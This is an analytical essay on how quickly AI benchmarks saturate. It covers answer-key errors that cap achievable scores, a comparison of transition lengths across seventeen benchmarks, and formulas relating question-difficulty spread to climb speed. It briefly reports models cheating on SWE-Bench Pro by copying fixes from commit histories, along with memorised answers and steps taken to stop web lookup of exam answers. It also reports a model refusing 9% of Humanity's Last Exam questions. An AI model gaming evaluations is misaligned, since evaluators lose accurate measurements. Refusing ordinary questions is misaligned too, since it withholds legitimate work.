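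Error estimates for FrontierMath changed most. After reviewers rechecked a random sample of problems, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors; the estimate at release was 7%. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The second version followed in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set (Epoch AI). For Tiers 1–3, the main set of problems, Epoch AI now uses an error rate of 43%, which puts the highest possible score on the first version at 57%.

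This changes how to read the 2025 analysis. If 70% of the problems were within models' reach and 43% were faulty, at least 13% must have been both. Either models sometimes gave the answer in the key to a faulty problem, or the 70% was too high. Both are plausible, since an ambiguous question can still lead most solvers to that answer, and Epoch AI's 70% relied on generous assumptions. Many of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 were probably faulty. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, which is also the share later judged sound, though this may be a coincidence.

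| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Share of items that can reject a correct answer | Ceiling if g is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,406 questions, using model agreement and expert review | about 3% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks | 16% | 84% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks | 23–25% | 75–77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | all 2,500 items | at least 26% of text-only items | 74% |
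| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, first version | the whole set | up to 43% | 57% |

### How a wrong ceiling changes the measured length

If nobody notices that a benchmark's ceiling is low, progress can look stalled when it is actually finished. OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. The transition to saturation ends at 90% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the transition still had about nine months to go at that pace. If the ceiling is 84%, the transition ends at a score of about 75%, which models had reached around the start of those six months.

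Smaller errors in the ceiling also matter. Suppose the score follows a logistic curve with a floor of zero and a true ceiling of 93%, but the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100%. The 90% mark then falls at 97% of the real range, where the curve is almost flat, so the measured transition is about a quarter too long. If the true ceiling is 90% or lower, the score never reaches the mark and the transition appears never to end.

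Setting the ceiling too low makes the transition look too short. If an audit puts the ceiling at 70% but the true ceiling is 100%, the measured length is about 30% too short. When an audit is doubtful, it is therefore better to report two lengths, one for each plausible ceiling.

The error rate also affects how much of the attainable range models appear to have covered. GPT-5's 29% on the first version of FrontierMath was 31% of that range under the original error estimate of 7%, but 51% under the later estimate of 43%. The effect on rankings can be much smaller. Removing the 125 questions with disputed answer keys from the medical benchmark raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied (*From Small to Large*).

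Sometimes a model scores above the estimated ceiling. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, compared with an estimated ceiling of 75–77%. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed 15% to 20% of the tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution. The auditors may have been too strict, because a model can sometimes work out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes), and Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after discovering this (The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

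Memorised answers can have the same effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned from memory roughly which software release had introduced it.

RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for classifying scanned documents from a single industry, is a more extreme case. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, which would put the ceiling at 89.5%, yet the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. To reach that score, a model must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong labels. It could learn to do so if the training documents have the same labelling mistakes, and some documents also appear more than once. A model could also use the identification codes printed on the documents, since a classifier that sees only these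 codes is 69% accurate.

Testers can investigate a score above the ceiling by checking the supposedly broken items that the model got right. If a solution follows from the task as written, the audit was probably wrong about that item. If the solution contains a detail the model could not have inferred, the model is more likely to have memorised or copied the answer. If results for individual items are available, testers can also rescore every model on the sound items alone. This brings the ceiling close to 100% and removes credit for matching wrong answer keys, but it doesn't remove credit for memorised answers to sound questions.

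## How long transitions have taken on different benchmarks

Scores on GPQA Diamond took 24 to 32 months to climb from 10% to 90% of the benchmark's range. On other well-known benchmarks, the same climb has taken from under five months to more than eight years. The newest benchmarks have the shortest transitions, but some of that pattern would appear even if AI progress had never sped up.

### Seventeen benchmarks compared

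ImageNet, the oldest benchmark in the table, tests whether a model can identify the main object in a photograph. GLUE and SuperGLUE each average the scores from several tests of reading and inference. MATH contains competition problems for school students, OSWorld contains routine tasks on a desktop computer, and Cybench contains hacking exercises. The three ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. FrontierMath has a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a harder set (Tier 4).

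Each crossing date is the release date of the first model or tool to reach the mark. A range means the ceiling or the exact date is uncertain. "Before release" means the first published score was already above the 10% mark.

| Benchmark and release | Floor | First score | Latest score | 10% crossed | 90% crossed | Transition length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2010) | 0.1% | 53% | 91% (2022) | before release | 2018–2021 | over 8 years |
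| GLUE (Apr 2018) | mixed | 70% | 91% (2022) | before release | 2019, with human level as ceiling | start missing |
| SuperGLUE (May 2019) | 47% | 71.5% | 91% (2022) | before release | Oct 2019, with human level as ceiling | start missing |
| ARC-AGI-1 (Nov 2019), all systems | 0% | 20% (2020) | over 90% (Dec 2025) | early 2020 | Dec 2025 | over 5½ years |
| ARC-AGI-1, language models only | 0% | 0% (2020) | over 90% (Dec 2025) | June 2024 | Dec 2025 | 18 months |
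| MMLU (Sept 2020) | 25% | 43.9% | 88–93% (since 2024) | Nov 2019 | Mar 2023–Sept 2024 | 40–58 months |
| MATH (Mar 2021) | 0% | 7% | 98% (2025) | Mar–June 2022 | Sept–Dec 2024 | 26–33 months |
| HumanEval (July 2021) | 0% | 28.8% | 94% (2024) | June 2021 | May 2024 | 35 months |
| GSM8K (Oct 2021) | 0% | 55% | 96% (2024) | before release | Mar 2023 | over 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond (Nov 2023) | 25% | 39% | 96.3% (2026) | Mar–July 2023 | July–Nov 2025 | 24–32 months |
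| OSWorld (Apr 2024) | 0% | 12% | 85.4% (June 2026) | before release | unfinished in June 2026 | over 26 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (Aug 2024) | 0% | 33% | 95.5% (June 2026) | Apr 2024 | Sept 2025–June 2026 | 18–26 months |
| Cybench (Aug 2024) | 0% | 17.5% | near 100% in 30 attempts (Feb 2026) | before release | unclear | start missing |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (Nov 2024) | 0% | under 2% | 87% (June 2026) | Dec 2024 | about June 2026 | 18 months or slightly more |
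| Humanity's Last Exam (Jan 2025), with tools | 0–5% | 8%, without tools | 74.2% (Nov 2026) | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | Nov 2026, if the ceiling is below 82% | 21–23 months or more |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 0–5% | 8% | 60.9% (Sept 2026) | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | unfinished | over 19 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (Mar 2025) | 0% | under 5% | 91.25% (Dec 2026) | by July 2025 | by Dec 2026 | under 21 months |
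| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | 0% | under 10% | 88% (June 2026) | Aug–Oct 2025 | about June 2026 | 8–10 months or slightly more |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Mar 2026), provider adapter | 0% | under 1%, standard harness | 100% (Dec 2026) | Apr–Sept 2026 | by Sept 2026 | under 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0% | under 1% | 81.2% (Dec 2026) | Apr–Sept 2026 | unfinished | unfinished |

On ImageNet, the best system in the 2010 contest already named the right object in about 53% of photographs. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports 91% accuracy for 2021 and a further gain of only 0.1 points in 2022. About 6% of the test labels are wrong. Models passed 90% of the highest achievable score in 2018 if those errors lower that score to 94%, or in 2021 if they don't lower it.

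The length of the MMLU transition also depends on the ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the benchmark's error rate at about 6.5% and the highest honest score at about 93%. He gives GPT-2's score as 32.4%, which is almost exactly the 10% mark. With that ceiling, GPT-4 finished the transition in March 2023 with 86.4%, 40 months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. With a ceiling of 97%, the 90% mark rises to 89.8%, and the first model above it was OpenAI's o1-preview, 18 months after GPT-4.

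FrontierMath changed versions partway through its transition. On the first version, Epoch AI measured 2% for o1-mini and 9% for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. With the corrected ceiling of 57%, o1's score rescales to 16%, so the transition had started. On the second version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so the model solved 36 and would have passed 90% with one more.

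The Tier 4 transition is short because it started at least eight months after the one on Tiers 1–3, and a single later model then brought both close to the end. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, which puts the Tier 4 start between August and October 2025.

These lengths are precise enough to distinguish a climb of under a year from one of four years, but too rough to rank HumanEval against MATH. The last MATH scores come from a subset of 500 problems, and OSWorld's maintainers repaired many of its tasks in 2025. On Cybench, models had one attempt at each task for the first score and 30 for the near-perfect one, so there is no fair end date. For benchmarks whose start is missing, the table gives a minimum length at best. Saturation of a benchmark is also weak evidence that models can do the job it imitates, because benchmark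 tasks are usually shorter and more clearly specified than real work.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one (*ARC Prize 2025* (2026)), so a ceiling of 100% is reasonable.

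Language models stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-1 for almost five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in May 2024. Programs built for the benchmark's puzzles did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the contests, announced a record of 39% in June 2024 and a score above 40% a month later. The length of the transition therefore depends greatly on whether specialised programs count.

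On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that an early version of o3 had scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Three months earlier, o1-preview had scored 18%. People who describe the benchmark as flat for five years and then solved within months are usually referring to this jump.

OpenAI never released that version. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored 53%. Grok 4 reached 67% in July, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% in December. Among models the public could use, scores rose from 14% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 90% in 18 months, with no single dominant jump. The announced result still better shows when a developer first had the ability, although at a very high price per puzzle.

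ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but leading models scored under 5% at its release in March 2025. The winner of the contest that ended in November 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. The contest runs entries offline on the organisers' machines, which excludes the big commercial models. The number of entries also grew, from 15,154 in 2025 to 98,208 across the two contests of 2026. Some of the rise in scores therefore comes from people working harder on these particular puzzles.

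ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 0.4%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra from early September. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

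Whether the ARC-AGI-3 transition is over depends on the harness. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. OpenAI had found in July that enabling two settings tripled GPT-5.6's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

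The table's "under 5 months" figure comes from comparing GPT-5.5 on the standard harness with GPT-6 Astra on the adapter. It assumes that GPT-5.5 would also have scored below 10% with the adapter. That's likely, since its score would have had to rise more than twentyfold to reach 10%, but rerunning GPT-5.5 with the adapter would show whether it's true.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real project and a bug report, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In the first trials, in October 2023, a search program picked files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write the whole fix in one go. The best model, Claude 2, solved 2% of the tasks.

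In April 2024, a group at Princeton released SWE-agent, a set of tools that let a model search the project, open and edit files, run the code and react to errors. GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the tasks with these tools, compared with 1.3% under the old method. On the 500 tasks that later became SWE-bench Verified, it solved 22% with the tools, the first score above 10%.

The version of GPT-4 in that test had been available since November 2023, five months before anyone built the software that showed it could score above near zero. Measured from the model's release instead of the tool's, the transition would be five months longer.

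Most of the later gains on SWE-bench Verified came from new models. The best score was 33% when OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% that October, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62% in February 2025, and GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August 2025. Developers also improved their tools over this period, so the models don't account for all of the gains.

The record stood at 80.9% in February 2026 after a slow half-year, then jumped again. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, scored 95.0%.

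Those scores are far above the 84% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. Even if Mythos 5 solved all of the sound tasks, it must also have passed nearly three-quarters of the roughly 82 tasks that the auditors judged faulty. Again, the model may have memorised the fixes, or the audit may have been too strict. If the true ceiling is 84%, the transition ended with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after 18 months. If it is close to 100%, the transition took about two years. The jump in 2026 makes it less likely that the ceiling alone explains the earlier slowdown.

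### Humanity's Last Exam

The paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 reported a best score of 8%. Lee starts from 13.4%, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, which covers only the text questions because the model could not read images. Less than two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

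The rise from 8% to 74.2% overstates the improvement in the models themselves, because the first score was without tools. The two series look like this:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 25.7% | 42.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 60.9% | 65.0% |
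| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | – | 74.2% |

Tools raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points but Fable 5.1's by only four. Vellum, an AI software company, took the Fable 5.1 scores from Anthropic's launch table. The newer models can presumably recall or work out more of what the older ones had to look up. A model that searches the web can also find the exam's answers. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another Claude model read every transcript, and counted an answer as wrong if Mythos Preview had found it in such a source (notes on the model card, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

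With tools, the best score stayed near 65% from spring to September 2026. The next release scored nine points higher, so the flat stretch was not a ceiling.

Whether Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% completes the transition depends on how much errors in the exam lower the highest achievable score. Estimates from the repaired questions put that ceiling between 74% and 84%, so 90% of the ceiling is between 67% and 76%. Fable 5.2 passes the lower mark and just misses the higher one. The best score without tools in September was below both.

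Safeguards also lower some of these scores. When the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5, the model refused to answer 9% of the questions and scored 53%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's figure was 57.8%. If the refused questions were of average difficulty, the refusals would explain the whole gap of about five points. A public model with strong safeguards can therefore reach a given score later than the same model without them.

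### Time at the floor and time in the climb

People often compare benchmarks by lifespan, the time from publication to saturation. This includes both the wait before models make any progress and the rise in scores that follows, and these two periods can differ greatly in length.

| Benchmark | From release to the 10% mark | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, language models only | 55 months | 18 months |
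| MATH | 12–16 months | 26–33 months |
| SWE-bench, counting from the original version | 6 months | 18–26 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 4 months | under 21 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 1 month | 18 months or slightly more |
| MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | none | 24–58 months |

ARC-AGI-1 lasted six years from publication to the 90% mark, while MMLU lasted between two and a half and four. But language models' scores took at least twice as long to climb on MMLU as on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 was already more than a quarter of the way up when MMLU was published, so the early part of that climb happened before the benchmark existed.

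How long scores stay near zero depends mostly on how far above current models the benchmark's designers aimed. It also depends on when someone builds the right tools, as SWE-bench shows. Neither factor has much to do with how quickly scores rise afterwards, so four years near zero doesn't make a four-year rise any more likely.

### Whether transitions are getting shorter

Sudden climbs in benchmark scores predate large language models. Of the benchmark histories from 2008 to 2021 that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape, 22% stayed flat and then rose sharply, 43% rose fairly steadily (ImageNet is an example), and 35% rose early and then flattened. The researchers also found that benchmarks tended to flatten quickly, especially in the later years.

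Their data can't show that climbs became shorter, because they scaled each history from its first result to its last rather than from floor to ceiling. They also included only histories with at least five records spread over at least a year, which excludes a benchmark that went from floor to ceiling in eight months and then had no new records.

Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) compares how long scores on different benchmarks took to rise from the first baseline to human level. GLUE took about a year. SuperGLUE, which was meant to replace it and last longer, was faster only if nearly reaching human level counts. Google's T5 came within a point of human level after five months, but models took 20 months to pass it. Scores on the harder benchmarks that followed, up to 2023, rose slightly more slowly, partly because researchers had begun to test models with few or no examples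 instead of training them on each task.

The trend toward shorter transitions looks much clearer in the main table. The transition that started in 2019, on MMLU, took 40–58 months. Later ones took 35 months on HumanEval (2021), 26–33 on MATH (2022), 24–32 on GPQA Diamond (2023), 18–26 on SWE-bench Verified (2024) and eight to ten, or slightly more, on FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025).

Much of this pattern would appear even if the typical length had never changed, because the list includes only finished transitions and later ones have had less time to finish. For example, a transition that began in August 2025 can have finished by December 2026 only if it took 16 months or less.

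A fairer test is whether each benchmark finished its climb within the same period, here 24 months. Five histories in the table have a visible start before 2024: MMLU, HumanEval, MATH, GPQA Diamond, and ARC-AGI-1 with all systems included. None of them clearly finished in time, though GPQA Diamond may have come close. Five more were near the start of their climb between early 2024 and early 2025. Of these, ARC-AGI-1 for language models finished in time, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 almost certainly did, and OSWorld did not. SWE-bench Verified did unless its ceiling is close to 100%, and Humanity's Last Exam did only if tools are allowed and its ceiling is below 82%.

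The increase from none out of five to between two and four out of five is only weak evidence that transitions have become shorter, because the groups are small and ARC-AGI-1 appears in both under different entry rules.

Changes in how people build benchmarks could produce a similar difference. Designers now often discard questions that current models can solve, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) observes that the classic way of building reasoning tests no longer works, and recommends looking for tasks that models still struggle with.

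The transition in the earlier ten-item example took 21 months. If the designers had first discarded every item that a model of ability 7 could solve, seven items would remain, with difficulties from 8 to 13. The transition would then run from ability 8 to ability 13 and take 15 months, even though the models improve at the same rate, because discarding the easy items removes the slow beginning of the climb. The spread of difficulty among the remaining items also affects the transition's length, and explains many of the differences between benchmarks.

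Filtering also makes scores rise above zero sooner. A model that fails a question once would sometimes get it right on another attempt. Some of the questions left after filtering are of this kind, so the next model can score above zero without being any better.

Other benchmarks drop out of the record. The 2023 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, left out some benchmarks because scores had barely moved, according to Vanessa Parli of Stanford HAI. Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 22% of language datasets in their sample appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. They also estimated that their source, the largest public collection of results, contained only about a third of published record scores. A benchmark that nobody runs any more might have had a slow or a fast transition, so it isn't clear which way these gaps bias the comparison.

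As more benchmarks come into use, the shortest transition among them will tend to get shorter, even if the typical one stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 and Tier 4 have the shortest transitions in the table, so they are poor guides to how long the transition would take on a randomly chosen new benchmark.

The recent transitions are also not independent of one another. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and raised scores on GPQA Diamond, MATH, ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath within a few months. Because one advance in training can shorten every transition under way at the time, several short transitions from the same period are weaker evidence than the same number spread over a decade.

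## How the spread of question difficulty sets the length

In the ten-item example, removing the easy items cut the transition from 21 months to 15, although the models improved at the same rate. Real benchmarks also differ in how widely their questions range in difficulty. When the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. The same gain adds only a few points on a benchmark whose questions range from easy to very hard.

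### A formula for the length

Ho and colleagues predict a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score changes as ability moves away from difficulty, and it is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if α is 1 and 98% if α is 4.

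The researchers used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not give it any release dates.

On a logistic curve, the climb from 10% to 90% is 2 ln 9, or 4.39, wide. The score here depends on α(C − D), so ability has to rise by 4.39/α between the two marks. If the ability of the best models rises by v units a year, the length in years is

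L = 4.39 / (αv)

Ho and colleagues estimate v at 0.55 units a year. At that pace, a benchmark takes eight years to go from near zero to saturation if its slope is 1, four years if its slope is 2, and one year if its slope is 8.

The units in this formula are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty is multiplied by ten and every slope is divided by ten. They also stay the same if 100 is added to every ability and difficulty, because only the gap between the two matters. To fix a scale, Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice doesn't affect the length, because if the units become ten times smaller, v becomes ten times larger and α ten times smaller, so αv is unchanged.

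The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same formula on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. They are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI-1 a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, or about 5 per unit. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. For ARC-AGI-1, the formula gives 1.5 years in ECI points and 1.6 years in Ho and colleagues' units. The results differ because the two estimates of v differ.

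### Predicted and observed lengths

Epoch AI publishes a second slope, 0.08, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. Epoch AI compares the two benchmarks at the same difficulty, 145.4 points. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

Fitting the same curve to Epoch AI's scores and ECI values gives rough slopes for four more benchmarks. The slope for FrontierMath is the roughest because it comes from only two scores, o1's and GPT-5's, both corrected for the 57% ceiling.

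| Benchmark | Slope per ECI point | ECI points from 10% to 90% | Predicted length at 14 points a year | Observed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 0.25 | 18 | 15 months | 11–13 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, language models only | 0.21 | 21 | 18 months | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 0.21 | 21 | 18 months | 18 months or slightly more |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 30 | 25 months | 24–32 months |
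| GSM8K | 0.13 | 34 | 29 months | over 16 months |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | 47 months | not known |

The predictions are close to the observed transitions where these exist, but partly because the scores that define each transition were also used to fit its slope. The calendar dates are a better test because they were not used in the fit. On ARC-AGI-1, the fitted curve puts the 10% mark at an ECI of 135, which a model first reached in September 2024, and the 90% mark at 156, which a model first reached in February 2026. Models actually crossed these marks in June 2024 and December 2025. Both crossings were two or three months earlier than the curve implies, so the predicted length was about right.

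FrontierMath is another partial test. The curve through the scores of o1 and GPT-5 predicts 93% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. The model scored 87% on the corrected version of the benchmark.

OTIS Mock AIME's transition was faster than predicted, probably because ability rises less steadily than the formula assumes. The first reasoning models raised the highest ECI from 130 to almost 137 in one day in September 2024. That jump fell almost entirely within the OTIS transition and was more than a third of the 18 points the transition covers. It would have had little effect on the length of a transition that covers 55 points.

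The match on GPQA Diamond is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel. Before September 2024, ability rose more slowly than 14 points a year, which should have made the climb longer. But GPT-4 was already well above the 10% mark on the fitted curve when it came out in March 2023, so there was less left to climb. The GSM8K figure is not a test, because most of that climb happened before Epoch AI's index begins in 2023.

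### From whole benchmarks to single questions

A benchmark's slope summarises what happens on its individual questions. Item response theory gives each question its own curve:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this formula to individual maths questions from several benchmarks to put models that took different tests on one scale. The fit penalises extreme values of a, with the penalty set so that 95% of the questions have a value within a factor of ten of the median. Even with that restriction, one question can go from almost never solved to almost always solved over a much shorter range of ability than another.

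A benchmark score is the average of these probabilities, so its transition is wider when the questions vary more in difficulty and when the transition on each question is wider. Even on a single question, the change is usually gradual, with a model solving it only occasionally at first and becoming reliable later.

Epoch AI sorted problems from American and international math competitions held in 2025 into difficulty levels from 2 to 9. Several models scored above 95% on every level up to 5, while no model had solved a level-9 problem even once. The same models would have appeared to saturate an exam made only from the lower levels and scored zero on one made only from level 9. At level 6, GPT-5 had the best score, 69%. It solved every problem at least once in four attempts, so it lost the other 31% through inconsistency. These samples are tiny, with four problems at level 6 and two at level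 9.

A simple formula combines the two effects. Suppose the question difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation d. Suppose also that a model's performance varies from one question to the next, as if its ability moved randomly around its usual level with standard deviation w. The model solves a question when this momentary level is above the question's difficulty. The gap between two independent quantities has a variance equal to the sum of their variances, here d² + w². A normal curve rises from 10% to 90% over 2.56 standard deviations, so the range of ability that the transition covers is

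2.56 · √(d² + w²)

In the ten-item example, d is 2.4 and w is zero. The formula gives 6.2 releases, but the actual number was seven. With so few items, a difference of that size is unsurprising.

The formula is easier to picture if we measure ability by task length. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Each doubling of the time horizon counts as one step. The trend Ho and colleagues found corresponds to a doubling about every four months.

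If w is 1.5 doublings, a model with a time horizon of one hour would succeed on 90% of 16-minute tasks and on 10% of tasks that take almost four hours. The table uses this value of w to show what happens to a benchmark whose typical task takes an hour.

| Difficulty spread d, in doublings | Middle two-thirds of the tasks | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Transition length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all one hour | 3.8 | 15 months |
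| 0.5 | 42 to 85 minutes | 4.1 | 16 months |
| 2 | 15 minutes to 4 hours | 6.4 | 26 months |
| 4 | 4 minutes to 16 hours | 10.9 | 44 months |

The formula adds the squares of d and w, so the larger of the two has most of the effect. Making the tasks more alike shortens the climb a lot when d is 4, but hardly at all when d is below 1. At this pace of progress, the climb would take 15 months even on a benchmark of equally long tasks, unless models became more consistent.

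These values can be matched roughly to real benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched its index, five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, according to its *FAQ*. GPQA Diamond's 30 points would then be six doublings, which implies a d of about 1.8. WeirdML's 55 points would be eleven doublings, which implies a d of about 4. OTIS Mock AIME would be 3.5 doublings, less than the minimum in the table. Either models are more consistent on contest problems than a w of 1.5 implies, or the conversion of five points per doubling is wrong for that part of the scale.

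### Steps, plateaus and smooth averages

The formula assumes that difficulties cluster around one middle value. Some benchmarks mix questions that need different skills, and if models acquire those skills at different times, the score can rise in steps.

Suppose half the questions need only text and the other half need a model to read diagrams. Within each half, all questions are equally hard, and w is again 1.5 doublings, or six months. If models become good at diagrams three years after they become good at text, the score climbs quickly to about 45%, takes 21 months to get from there to 55%, then climbs quickly again. The whole transition takes 46 months, although each half on its own would take 15. During the slow stretch, models can answer most of the text questions but few of the diagram questions. Separate scores for the two types would show this, but someone who saw only the overall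 score might conclude that half the questions were broken.

When a benchmark has many different kinds of task, the individual steps tend to be harder to distinguish. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents improve while they work, illustrates this best. It gave five models 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. Each model worked on each task three times, for 12 hours each time, and the study tracked its best score so far.

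On single tasks, the curves had little in common. Some rose smoothly, while others stayed flat for hours and then jumped. Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's progress followed this curve almost exactly:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time at which it is halfway to that score, and β is its steepness. This is the same S-shape that Ho and colleagues use, with the logarithm of working time in place of ability. This shape accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in every model's average curve. The error shrank steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

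The horizontal axis in EdgeBench is hours of work on a task, so the study doesn't show how many months a benchmark takes to saturate. It does support the more general point that a total can rise smoothly while its parts change abruptly. A benchmark score can therefore rise smoothly even if models gain individual abilities suddenly.

The near-perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a best-so-far score can't fall and the average of many such scores is bound to be smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the chosen one. A straight line against log time fitted clearly worse, at 0.72. The data establish that the average is S-shaped, but they are hardly enough to tell which S-shaped curve it follows.

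### The designer's trade-off

A benchmark designer with a fixed number of questions has to choose between measuring a wide range of ability and measuring one level precisely. The slope formula puts numbers on this choice. At a score of 50%, chance gives a benchmark of N questions a standard error of 0.5/√N. The score there rises by α/4 for each point of ability. Dividing one by the other gives the error in ability:

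2 / (α√N)

With 200 questions and ARC-AGI-1's slope, the error is 0.7 ECI points, or two and a half weeks of progress. With WeirdML's shallower slope, it is 1.8 points, or more than six weeks. A benchmark with the shallower slope would need about seven times as many questions to be as precise, but its scores stay between 10% and 90% for 55 ECI points of progress instead of 21.

Precision also falls towards the ends of the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using FrontierMath Tier 4. A model's ECI can be inferred to within 0.75 points from a score of 50%, but only to within 4 points from a score of 95%, which is about five times the uncertainty. This estimate assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, which the paper says fits badly near the ends, where real scores vary less. Epoch AI lets the noise shrink towards 0% and 100% in its own calculations. On that assumption,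 the uncertainty at 95% would be about 2.3 times that at 50%.

A designer who wants to rank this year's leading models therefore has good reason to write questions of similar difficulty, just above what those models can do. Such a benchmark is precise but saturates quickly, so short transitions are partly a side effect of designing benchmarks to rank current models well.

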